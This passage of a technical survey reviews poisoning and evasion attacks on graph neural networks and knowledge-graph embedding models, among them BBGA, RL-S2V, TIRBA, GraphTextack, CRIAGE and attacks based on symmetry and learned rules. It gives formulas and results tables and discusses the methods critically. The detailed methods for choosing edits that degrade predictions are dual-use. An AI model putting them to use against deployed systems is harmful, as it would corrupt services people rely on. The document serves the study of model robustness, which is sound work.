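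| Dataset | Budget | Random links | DICE | Metattack | BBGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 20% | 21.3 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| Cora | 80% | 32.7 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 37.1 |
| Citeseer | 20% | 27.3 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 29.4 |
| Citeseer | 80% | 33.7 | 37.2 | 36.7 | 39.5 |
| Cora-ML | 20% | 24.8 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 30.3 |
| Cora-ML | 80% | 47.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

BBGA did the most damage in every test, but the budgets are very large. On Cora, a 20% budget is about 1,000 changed links, and at that budget BBGA did only 2.6 points more damage than adding links at random. The method also assumes that clusters roughly match the classes. This is reasonable for citation graphs but doubtful for heterophilic ones, which Zhan and Pei didn't test.

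### Simple rules

DICE is the simplest way to exploit homophily, but its results above suggest it needs good labels. When it used clusters instead of true classes, it did no better than random on Cora at the smaller budget.

Attack rules based on the number of links each node has need no labels. In a GCN, a neighbour with one link counts five times as much as one with 49 links, so deleting a target's links to poorly connected neighbours should affect it most.

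Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, in *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, tested this rule on models that rank nodes in search results. They call their attacks poisoning, but their method doesn't retrain the victim, so by the usual definition the attacks are evasion. They used three datasets and two models, with one to five deletions per target. In five of the six combinations, the low-degree rule pushed targets further down the ranking than Nettack did at every budget. On PubMed with one of the models, the average demotion after one deletion was 14.6 for the rule and 1.9 for Nettack. Nettack was designed to cause misclassification, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, but the results show that counting links can work better than using a surrogate's gradients.

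Hosseini and colleagues' own method was stronger, with a demotion of 23.3 in the same test. Unlike a simple rule, it uses the victim's scores. For each training target, the attacker records the score with the graph intact, then again with each of the target's links removed in turn. A target with 20 links requires 21 evaluations, each of which may average over several search queries. A small model then learns to predict which deletions do the most harm.

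### Learning from the victim's answers

Reinforcement learning lets an attacker learn a general strategy from this kind of feedback. RL-S2V, from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), was the first such attack on graphs. It is an evasion attack, because the victim has already been trained on the clean graph. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the setup, the agent sees the current graph and the target, and each action adds or removes one link. The reward is zero until the last edit, when it is positive if the victim misclassifies the target. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the eventual reward of each possible action.

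RL-S2V has little feedback to learn from, because it gets only one yes-or-no answer for each series of edits. In the 2019 tests by Chang and colleagues, it took 223 seconds per target on Citeseer, about 17 times as long as GF-Attack. It lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 5.2 points, compared with 7.6 for GF-Attack. According to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a later attack called ReWatt outperformed RL-S2V, partly because it balanced additions and removals better.

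NIPA applies the same approach to poisoning. Its agent injects fake nodes and, as *Reinforcement learning on graphs* (2022) explains, chooses both their links and their labels. This assumes an unusually powerful attacker, because the owner must accept the false labels as training data. Measuring each trial's true effect requires retraining the model. NIPA worked better on sparser graphs.

Recent work on node injection has mostly returned to evasion. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) presents TIRBA, which gives each target one new neighbour. The attacker sees the victim's class probabilities, and the reward is the increase in the loss, which is more informative than RL-S2V's yes-or-no reward. The agent starts from the average features of the class that the victim ranks second for the target, and this guidance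 contributed more than the attack's other new parts. The table shows misclassification rates in per cent. G²A2C is an earlier reinforcement-learning attack.

| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Random node | G²A2C | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 19.8 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 63.8 |
| Cora | GAT | 21.0 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 51.1 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 31.6 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 74.0 |
| PubMed | GCN | 23.7 | 62.8 | 81.2 | 88.8 |
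| PubMed | GAT | 23.6 | 63.4 | 87.8 | 94.0 |

The gains on Cora are large. On PubMed, where success rates were highest, learning contributed least, because a random node already misled the victims on more than 60% of targets. These tests also allowed only one link, which always goes to the target, so the agent learned to choose only the new node's features. Lan and Yuan say that the attacker can make only a limited number of queries, but they don't give the number, so readers can't tell whether a service that limits or monitors queries would stop the attack.

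### GraphTextack

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) presents a poisoning attack on graphs whose nodes carry text, such as papers with abstracts. The victims use a language model to turn the text into features for a GNN. The attacker injects new nodes but can't change existing ones, and can query the victim for class probabilities.

The attack chooses each new node by evolutionary search. It starts with random candidates, each consisting of a set of links and a class. The node's features come from an existing node that the victim assigns to that class, so the attack reuses text instead of writing any. In each generation, it keeps the candidates with the highest fitness, combines pairs of them and makes random changes. The fitness of a candidate is

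$$\alpha\,\Delta_{conf} + \beta\,PR$$

where $\Delta_{conf}$ is the average change in the victim's confidence about nodes up to two steps from the new one. $PR$ is the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two.

The confidence change comes from the current victim, before any retraining, so the search in effect designs an evasion attack, as Nettack does.

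The number of queries grows with the number of candidates, generations and injected nodes. With 20 candidates and 10 generations, for example, each injected node would need up to 200 evaluations, and adding 1% more nodes to Cora would need about 5,400. For each evaluation, the victim must make predictions for a whole neighbourhood in a graph that includes the candidate. The attacker must therefore be able to submit trial graphs, which an ordinary prediction service may not allow.

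The table shows the accuracy (%) of one victim, the general-purpose graph model One-for-All, after training on graphs with 5% more nodes. Preferential attachment is a simple rule that links new nodes to well-connected ones.

| Dataset | No attack | Preferential attachment | Best other attack | GraphTextack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 72.4 | 62.6 (Nettack) | 62.0 |
| PubMed | 71.7 | 51.0 | 43.1 (WTGIA) | 42.1 |
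| WikiCS | 76.3 | 70.0 | 61.0 (WTGIA) | 61.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4 | 69.3 | 66.7 (G²A2C) | 66.6 |
| ogbn-products | 83.5 | 75.3 | 69.5 (GANI) | 69.1 |

GraphTextack lowered accuracy substantially, but barely more than the best rival attack did, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On four of the five datasets, the best rival used a surrogate, which weakens Ma and colleagues' argument that surrogates can't approximate victims whose features come from a language model. GraphTextack's lead was clearer on Cora with 1% more nodes, where accuracy fell to 74.0%, compared with 75.5% under the next best attack.

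On WikiCS with the 5% budget, removing the confidence term, which depends on the victim's answers, from the fitness function raised accuracy from 61.4% to 66.8%. Nearly two thirds of the accuracy loss therefore remained when the search used only PageRank.

### How far these attacks are independent of the model

GF-Attack and SPAC need no access to the victim, but they assume that it filters features through the graph in a particular way. Chang and colleagues state this as a formal assumption, and all five of their victims fit it at least approximately. They did not test a GAT, where the links alone don't determine the filter because the weight given to each neighbour also depends on the features and on training.

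Lin and colleagues criticize Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack as specific to one model, but they derive their own distance from the filter of a single GCN layer, which multiplies each component by $1-\lambda$. Two such layers, ignoring self-links and the non-linear function, multiply it by $(1-\lambda)^2$. An edit that moves an eigenvalue from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a change of 1 in the spectral distance but leaves the two-layer factor at 0.25. The only victim they tested was a two-layer GCN, so their results provide little evidence about other architectures.

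Attacks that learn from queries make fewer assumptions about the victim's design but depend more on the particular victim. TIRBA's training method worked against four architectures, but the rewards came from the model under attack, so the results don't show that an agent trained against a GCN could attack a GAT without further queries.

Some evidence suggests that learned attack strategies can transfer between models. Chang and colleagues describe their version of RL-S2V as learning a strategy for attacking GCNs, and on Cora it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for a GCN, 5.6 for SGC and 5.2 for DeepWalk. If they reused one strategy for all three, it worked about as well on the other two models as on the GCN. However, SGC is nearly the same model as a GCN, and each attack changed only one link.

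## Poisoning knowledge-graph embeddings with access to the model

Attackers of knowledge graphs face the same two-level problem as attackers of GNNs, but the GNN methods for solving it mostly don't apply to knowledge-graph embeddings. The main attacks from 2019 to 2021 instead use the model's learned vectors to estimate how adding or deleting one triple would affect a chosen fact. They assume a white-box attacker who has the training graph, the architecture and the vectors, but can edit only triples.

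### Why edge-flipping attacks do not carry over

Metattack and PGD calculate how the attacker's loss changes with each entry of the adjacency matrix. This works for a GNN because it computes its output from the matrix. A KGE model looks up the vectors of the head, relation and tail in a table, and uses the graph only as a list of training examples. Bhardwaj points out that the lookup gives the attacker no straightforward gradient with respect to the graph. A knowledge graph also needs a separate adjacency matrix for each relation. For FB15k-237, these matrices have about 50 billion entries in total, compared with 3.9 million node pairs in Cora-ML.

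An attacker who adds only triples that contain one particular entity still has about 3.4 million to choose from in FB15k-237. Deletions are much easier to search, because an entity has at most a few thousand existing triples.

A trained model predicts by looking up stored vectors, so editing the graph has no effect until the owner retrains the model. This rules out evasion attacks that edit the graph, so all the attacks in this section are poisoning attacks.

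When the model ranks candidates, lowering a true fact's score does harm only if another candidate overtakes it. An attacker can also succeed by raising a competitor's score.

The attacks mostly try to move the vectors of entities. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, note that Freebase has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation. Each relation therefore occurs in far more facts than a typical entity does, so a few edits would hardly move its vector.

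### Pushing an entity's vector

A TransE model with one number per vector shows how a false triple can lower a true triple's score. The target fact has head 0, relation 1 and tail 1, so it fits perfectly and scores 0. The attacker adds a triple with the same head, a relation at 2 and a tail at 2.5. This triple fits only if the head moves to 0.5, which would lower the target's score to −0.5.

How far the head moves depends on its other facts. Suppose that retraining moves only the head, to the average of the positions that best fit its training facts, and that the target's closest competitor is a wrong tail at 1.3. The wrong tail overtakes the correct one when the head passes 0.15. If the head has one existing fact, which fits best at 0, the false triple moves the head to 0.25 and the target drops to second place. With nine such facts, the head moves only to 0.05 and the target stays first.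 Real training moves the other vectors too, so part of the movement might be in the false triple's own tail instead of the head.

Zhang and colleagues search for harmful edits in three steps. First, they find the small shift of the head's vector that lowers the target's score fastest:

$$\epsilon^* = -\eta\,\frac{\partial f(h,r,t)}{\partial \mathbf{h}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the shift. They then score each possible edit by how much it should help the head move that way. For deleting an existing fact $(h, r_i, t_i)$ and adding a new one $(h, r_j, t_j)$, the scores are

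$$f(\mathbf{h}, r_i, t_i) - \lambda_1 f(\mathbf{h}+\epsilon^*, r_i, t_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_2 f(\mathbf{h}+\epsilon^*, r_j, t_j) - \lambda_3 f(\mathbf{h}, r_j, t_j)$$

where the $\lambda$s are weights. Finally, they make the highest-scoring edits that the budget allows. The best deletions are facts that fit the old position but not the new one, and the best additions are the reverse. In the example, with a shift of 0.5 and all weights equal to 1, the false triple scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. To save time, the attack can score a random sample of the possible additions.

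An indirect version of the attack edits facts about other entities and relies on retraining to carry the change to the target. It favours paths through entities with few facts, because those entities' embeddings are easier to move.

The tests used 100 random test facts from each of FB15k and WN18, the uncorrected predecessors of FB15k-237 and WN18RR. The attacked models were TransE; TransR, which first projects entities into a separate space for each relation; and RESCAL, which represents each relation as a matrix. For each target, the attacker could delete up to four triples or add up to eight on FB15k, and delete one or add up to six on WN18. The table gives the targets' MRR after retraining.

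| Dataset | Model | No attack | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k | TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k | RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| WN18 | TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18 | TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
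| WN18 | RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

On WN18, a single deletion per target removed most of the MRR. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to WN18 having fewer facts per entity, which fits the one-dimensional example. Additions on FB15k did little more harm than random ones. The indirect attacks were also weak. With 60 additions per target on FB15k, TransE's MRR fell only to 0.23. Differences of a few hundredths in these tests are hard to interpret because random edits sometimes raised the MRR by that much.

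*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) also treats the deletion attack as a way to explain predictions, because the facts whose removal would do the most harm are presumably the ones a prediction depends on.

### CRIAGE: estimating the effect of one triple

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, use a method called CRIAGE to estimate more directly how retraining would change the target's score. They consider only triples with the same tail as the target and assume that only the tail's vector will change.

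In DistMult, multiplying the head and relation vectors element by element gives a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and the score is the dot product $\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{t}$. ConvE has the same form but calculates $\mathbf{z}$ with its network. If an added triple has the vector $\mathbf{z}'$ and the model gives it probability $\varphi$ of being true, the tail's estimated movement is

$$\Delta\mathbf{t} = (1-\varphi)\big(H + \varphi(1-\varphi)\,\mathbf{z}'\mathbf{z}'^{\top}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{z}'$$

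The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the tail's vector, so it measures how strongly the existing facts constrain that vector. The factor $1-\varphi$ is largest for triples to which the model assigns a low probability. The target's score changes by $\mathbf{z}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{t}$.

Suppose each vector is a single number, the tail is 1, the target's $z$ is 2 and $H$ is 1. The target scores 2. An added triple with $z'=-1$ scores −1, so $\varphi$ is about 0.27, and the formula gives a movement of −0.73/1.20, or about −0.61. The target's score should fall by about 1.2. If $H$ were 10, it would fall by only about 0.14.

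For deletions, CRIAGE can check every existing fact that has the target's tail. For additions, it would have to check up to 4.5 million candidates per target on YAGO3-10, a graph with 123,170 entities, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues use gradients to search for the most harmful $\mathbf{z}'$ and a second neural network to convert it into a head and relation. On test triples, this network recovered the correct pair 90% to 98% of the time.

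The estimated ranking of the edits nearly matched the ranking from actual retraining on two small graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104 entities), with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

For the larger datasets, they added one false triple for each target and retrained the model. One variant of the attack tries to raise the score of the wrong answer ranked closest to the target instead of lowering the target's own score. Another picks whichever of the two has the larger estimated effect. The table gives the MRR over 5,000 test triples.

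| Dataset | Model | No attack | Random | Lower the target | Raise a wrong answer | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10 | DistMult | 0.458 | 0.442 | 0.379 | 0.387 | 0.372 |
| YAGO3-10 | ConvE | 0.497 | 0.474 | 0.454 | 0.441 | 0.423 |
| WN18 | DistMult | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.890 | 0.860 | 0.838 |
| WN18 | ConvE | 0.940 | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.865 | 0.849 |

Raising a wrong answer did more damage in three of the four cases. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that false facts are easier to influence because the graph contains no evidence for them. The attack was also much stronger on 100 facts that the model ranked first by the smallest margins. The MRR on these facts fell from 1.0 to 0.66 for DistMult on YAGO3-10, compared with 0.91 after random additions.

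Many of the chosen triples are absurd, such as one that gives a Polish municipality the gender "Amsterdam". Such triples work by making the tail look like a different type of entity, but a simple check for valid gender values would reject this one.

### Finding the facts behind a prediction

*Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) uses techniques for explaining a model's predictions. For each target, the attack estimates which of the training triples sharing an entity with it had the most influence on the prediction, and deletes that triple. The paper compares three types of estimate.

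- Instance similarity compares the triples as the model represents them. For DistMult, each triple's vector is the element-wise product of its head, relation and tail.
- Gradient similarity compares how the two triples would change the model's parameters in training. A training triple that pushes the parameters in the same direction as the target has probably supported it.
- Influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss. With $g$ for a triple's gradient and $H$ for the second derivatives of the loss over all parameters, the influence of triple $x$ on target $\tau$ is $g(\tau)^\top H^{-1} g(x)$.

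For additions, the attacker copies the most influential triple but replaces the entity it doesn't share with the target. The replacement is the entity whose vector is least similar.

The tests allowed one edit per target and used up to 100 targets that the original model ranked first, so the MRR started at 1.00. The table gives the MRR after one deletion per target. The similarity columns use the cosine of the angle between vectors, one of three measures tested.

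| Dataset | Model | Random, anywhere | Random, nearby | Zhang and colleagues | Instance similarity | Gradient similarity | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
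| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

On WN18RR, one well-chosen deletion pushed many correct answers out of first place. The TransE result on this dataset is the least certain because the model ranked only 15 test triples first. When re-tested on DistMult, CRIAGE lowered the MRR to 0.73 on WN18RR and 0.62 on FB15k-237.

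DistMult's symmetry may explain much of the success on WN18RR. A triple and its reverse have identical vectors in DistMult, so if the reverse of the target is in the training data, instance similarity gives that reverse the highest possible score. WN18RR includes a symmetric relation between words derived from each other, so the reverse of a true fact under this relation is also true. Deleting that reverse removes almost direct evidence for the target.

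The attacks account for little of the large drops in MRR on FB15k-237. Deleting 100 random triples out of 272,115 could hardly damage the model, yet DistMult's MRR dropped from 1.00 to 0.68. This is probably because the targets were facts that the model had ranked first after one training run, and it ranked some of them lower after a new run. The best deletion attack on DistMult lowered the MRR by only 0.12 more than random deletion did.

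Influence functions needed the most computation but brought little benefit. For DistMult on WN18RR, they took 79 minutes to choose the deletions, while instance similarity took less than a tenth of a second and did slightly more damage. Instance similarity failed on ConvE on the same dataset, perhaps because ConvE's triple vectors come from a deeper network.

Additions were much weaker than deletions. On WN18RR, the best additions lowered the MRR to between 0.86 and 0.89 for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, and for TransE none did as much harm as random additions nearby. On FB15k-237, the best additions lowered the MRR by only 0.02 to 0.04 more than the best random additions did.

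### Raising decoys through relation patterns

Attacks that add triples became stronger when they targeted the ranking itself. In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) choose a false "decoy" fact and try to raise it above the target. For a target $(s, r, o)$, the decoy might be $(s, r, o')$, with the wrong tail. The attacker does not add the decoy itself, because the usual evaluation removes known training facts from the ranking. Instead, the attacker uses one of three patterns to add triples from which the model may infer the decoy.

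- With symmetry, the attacker adds the reverse of the decoy, $(o', r, s)$.
- With inversion, the attacker adds $(o', r_i, s)$, where $r_i$ is the inverse of $r$, as "owned by" is of "owns".
- With composition, the attacker adds two linked facts, $(s, r_1, o'')$ and $(o'', r_2, o')$, that together suggest the decoy. For example, a person's birthplace and that city's country suggest a nationality.

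The attacker uses the relations' vectors to find suitable relations. In TransE, the vectors of two inverse relations should add up to about zero, and those of $r_1$ and $r_2$ should add up to about the vector of $r$. In the multiplicative models, the element-wise product of the vectors of two inverse relations should be close to a vector of ones, and the product for $r_1$ and $r_2$ should be close to the vector of $r$.

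There are three ways of choosing the decoy. The simplest takes the wrong answer ranked just below the target. Another takes the entity whose vector is least similar to the correct one. The third looks for decoys that break the pattern, according to the model's own probabilities. If the model gives the added facts a joint probability $a$ and the decoy a probability $b$, the pattern's "soft truth" is

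$$1 - a(1-b)$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, this is only 0.19, because the model gives the premise a high score and the conclusion a low one. For symmetry in DistMult, $a$ and $b$ are equal and the minimum is at 0.5, so the method picks decoys that the model scores near 0.5.

Symmetry is especially effective against DistMult because the decoy and its reverse always get the same score. Adding the reverse therefore has the same effect as adding the decoy, but the evaluation doesn't remove the decoy from the ranking. With TransE, however, if the model fits $(o', r, s)$ perfectly, the decoy $(s, r, o')$ misses by twice the length of $r$, so any damage must come mainly from the movement of $s$. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the same explanation.

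They tested the attacks on facts that the original model ranked in the top ten. The symmetry and inversion attacks each added two triples per target, one for each side of the target triple, and the composition attack added four. The table gives the MRR after retraining, for whichever way of choosing the decoy did the most damage in each case.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | Random, nearby | Zhang and colleagues | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
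|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
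| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Attacks based on symmetry did the most damage, or tied for the most, in every row. The budgets were small per target, but the totals were not. DistMult on WN18RR had 1,315 targets, so the attack could add as many as 2,630 triples, about 3% of the training set.

Inversion did little here because both datasets exclude inverse relations. On the older WN18, which keeps them, inversion was the strongest attack on ComplEx, lowering the MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. Composition backfired on TransE, raising the MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to at least 0.53. It raised the decoys as intended, but it also raised the targets, perhaps because the added patterns helped the model in general.

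Bhardwaj later compared the two approaches, with two additions per target against ComplEx. On WN18RR, the best attribution attack lowered the MRR to 0.75 and symmetry lowered it to 0.56. On FB15k-237, the results were 0.54 and 0.51 respectively. In one of the symmetry attacks on WN18RR, the worst-affected target, which fell more than 13,000 places, had 11 neighbouring triples, while the least affected had 146.

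### Which steps need the model

| Attack | What the graph alone provides | What the model provides |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | existing facts about the target's entity | direction of the shift, score of each edit |
| CRIAGE | existing facts with the same tail | vectors, second derivatives, training data for the second network |
| Attribution | existing facts that share an entity with the target | similarity or influence, choice of replacement entity |
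| Symmetry | relation and form of the added triple | choice of decoy |
| Inversion | form of the added triple | inverse relation, choice of decoy |
| Composition | form of the two added triples | both relations, choice of decoy and linking entity |

The symmetry attack needs the least from the model, but its effect can depend heavily on how the decoy is chosen. Against DistMult on WN18RR, even the least effective of the three selection methods lowered the MRR to 0.66, compared with 0.82 for the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Against TransE on the same dataset, choosing decoys by soft truth raised the MRR from 0.36 to 0.57, while the other two methods lowered it to about 0.25.

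An attacker could also carry out some of the other steps without the model. They could find inverse relations by counting how often two relations link the same entities in opposite directions, and later rule-based attacks use regularities of this kind. They can also get the vectors by training a model of their own. The tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues are close to this case, because the attacker used vectors learned from the clean graph and the poisoned model was a new one with the same architecture and settings.

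## Poisoning knowledge-graph embeddings without access to the model

An attacker who can't see a link predictor's vectors needs another way to tell which triples affect its predictions. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) suggests designing false facts on a surrogate embedding model and using them against a different one, since some models, such as TransE and TransR, behave much alike. Most black-box attacks on link predictors, however, don't rely on a particular embedding model and instead use changes in the victim's scores, rules learned from the graph, or text about the entities. Nearly all of these poisoning attacks assume that the attacker has the whole training graph.

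### Changes in the target's score

RATA, the reinforcement-learning attack by Banerjee and colleagues, tries sets of false triples and measures how much each set lowers the target's score after retraining. It only adds triples, and its targets are true facts missing from the training graph.

To avoid comparing every possible triple, RATA uses three neural networks that choose a head, then a relation, then a tail. For a graph the size of FB15k-237, this reduces each addition from about 50 billion options to about 29,000. The attacker's program gets its reward only after the last addition in a sequence of $T$:

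$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{T}+\varepsilon\Big)\,(s-s')$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the target's scores before and after poisoning, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant below 1. The first factor favours longer sequences. Each sequence has a limit on its total risk, so the triples in a longer one must be less suspicious. A triple's risk is one minus the score that the clean model gives it, as if a moderator used the link predictor to screen new facts.

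One test targeted 100 facts in WN18 that the model had scored highly. With the same total risk as the earlier white-box attacks, RATA lowered TransE's MRR from 0.41 to 0.26, while the attack by Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.29. RATA matched that attack with about 80% of the risk. Against DistMult, CRIAGE was slightly stronger, with an MRR of 0.27 compared with 0.28 for RATA.

By default, RATA tries 100 sequences per target and retrains the model for each one, so attacking 100 targets separately would take about 10,000 training runs. Banerjee and colleagues call the attack black-box, but it represents the graph by the embeddings of its facts. An attacker without the victim's embeddings would again need a surrogate model to compute embeddings.

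### Rules that predict the target

*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) replaces both embeddings and scores with logical rules, such as the rule that people have the nationality of the country where they were born. A rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that are correct. The attack has three steps.

1. Spend 100 seconds learning short rules from the training graph with a program called AnyBURL.
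2. Find the rules that predict the target from existing facts, and take the one with the highest confidence.
3. Delete the fact that this rule used, or one at random if it used two.

For example, the attack traced the prediction that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese to two facts: she was born in Tokyo, and Tokyo is in Japan. The rule linking these facts to the prediction has a confidence of 0.76, and deleting either fact stops the rule from applying. To add a triple instead of deleting one, the attacker takes the fact that would have been deleted and replaces one of its entities with a random, unsuitable one, which produces a senseless statement about an entity in the target prediction.

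Betz and colleagues also found a flaw in how Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their attribution attacks. After the attack, the older procedure no longer filtered the deleted triples and most of the test facts out of the ranking, so these true answers could appear above the target. In one check, this change in filtering alone lowered the MRR from 1.0 to 0.756 without any retraining, and the full attack lowered it to 0.619.

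This fault helps explain why deleting random triples had appeared to lower DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 from 1.00 to 0.68. With the filter corrected, retraining on the original graph lowered the MRR only to about 0.87, so the change of filter probably caused more of the earlier fall than retraining did.

The table gives the targets' MRR under the corrected procedure, averaged over five runs with one edit per target. "Best earlier" is the strongest of seven white-box attacks in each case, which favours the earlier attacks.

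| Dataset | Model | Retraining only | Random deletion | Best earlier deletion | Rule deletion | Best earlier addition | Rule addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.244 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
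| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

The rule-based deletions came within 0.007 of the best white-box attack in every case, so access to the model added almost nothing. On FB15k-237, though, even the best deletions lowered the MRR by no more than 0.05 beyond the effect of retraining. Random additions against ConvE did more damage on that dataset than rule-based additions, lowering the MRR to 0.788.

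The rules also support the idea that symmetry made WN18RR so vulnerable, because many of its targets follow directly from their reverse triples. The usual way of choosing targets favours such facts because it requires the model to rank the correct answer first in both directions. Sawashiro's nationality has more support, since FB15k-237 also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, so the model can still predict it after losing one fact.

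### Rules for lowering overall performance

Without chosen targets, the attacker has to judge how much each triple matters to the graph as a whole. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, do this with rules learned by NCRL, a neural rule learner. Their attacker has no access to the victim model or the test triples.

The deletion attack takes the 50 most confident rules for each relation and removes the triples that these rules correctly predict, whereas Betz and colleagues remove the triples that serve as a rule's premises. Suppose the nationality rule makes 100 predictions and the graph contains 76 of them. Deleting 30 of those facts would lower the rule's accuracy from 76% to 46%, so a model would have weaker evidence from which to learn the pattern.

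For additions, the attacker starts with the ten lowest-confidence rules for each relation and makes them worse by replacing one relation in each rule with another that often occurs with the same entities. The attacker then adds the false facts that the altered rules predict. The paper's example of a false rule that an attacker might want a model to learn is that people were born in the country where they studied. The replacement relation's shared entities matter because a randomly chosen relation may fit no facts. On WN18RR, DistMult's MRR fell to 0.244 with this method but stayed at 0.399 with random replacement.

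The table gives the MRR over all test triples with a 10% budget. That budget is about 27,000 triples on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR. CompGCN is a GNN for knowledge graphs, and RNNLogic makes predictions from learned rules.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | Random deletion | Rule deletion | Random addition | Rule addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
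| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| FB15k-237 | CompGCN | 0.352 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.346 | 0.348 |
| FB15k-237 | RNNLogic | 0.331 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.324 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.154 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR | CompGCN | 0.464 | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.444 | 0.458 |
| WN18RR | RNNLogic | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 0.394 |

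The rules were most useful against RNNLogic and for additions on WN18RR. Elsewhere they often did little more damage than random edits. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models, and in five of the 28 comparisons random edits lowered the MRR more than the rules did, each time against CompGCN or R-GCN, both GNNs. Additions on WN18RR caused a large drop in MRR for DistMult, but the share of correct answers in the top ten fell only from 52.9% to 47.7%, so most of these answers slipped a few places and stayed in the top ten.

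They also adapted two attribution attacks to this task, using TransE as a surrogate and random training triples as targets. On WN18RR, the deletions these attacks chose damaged six of the seven models less than random deletions did. An attack that is very effective against chosen facts may therefore be a poor way to lower overall performance.

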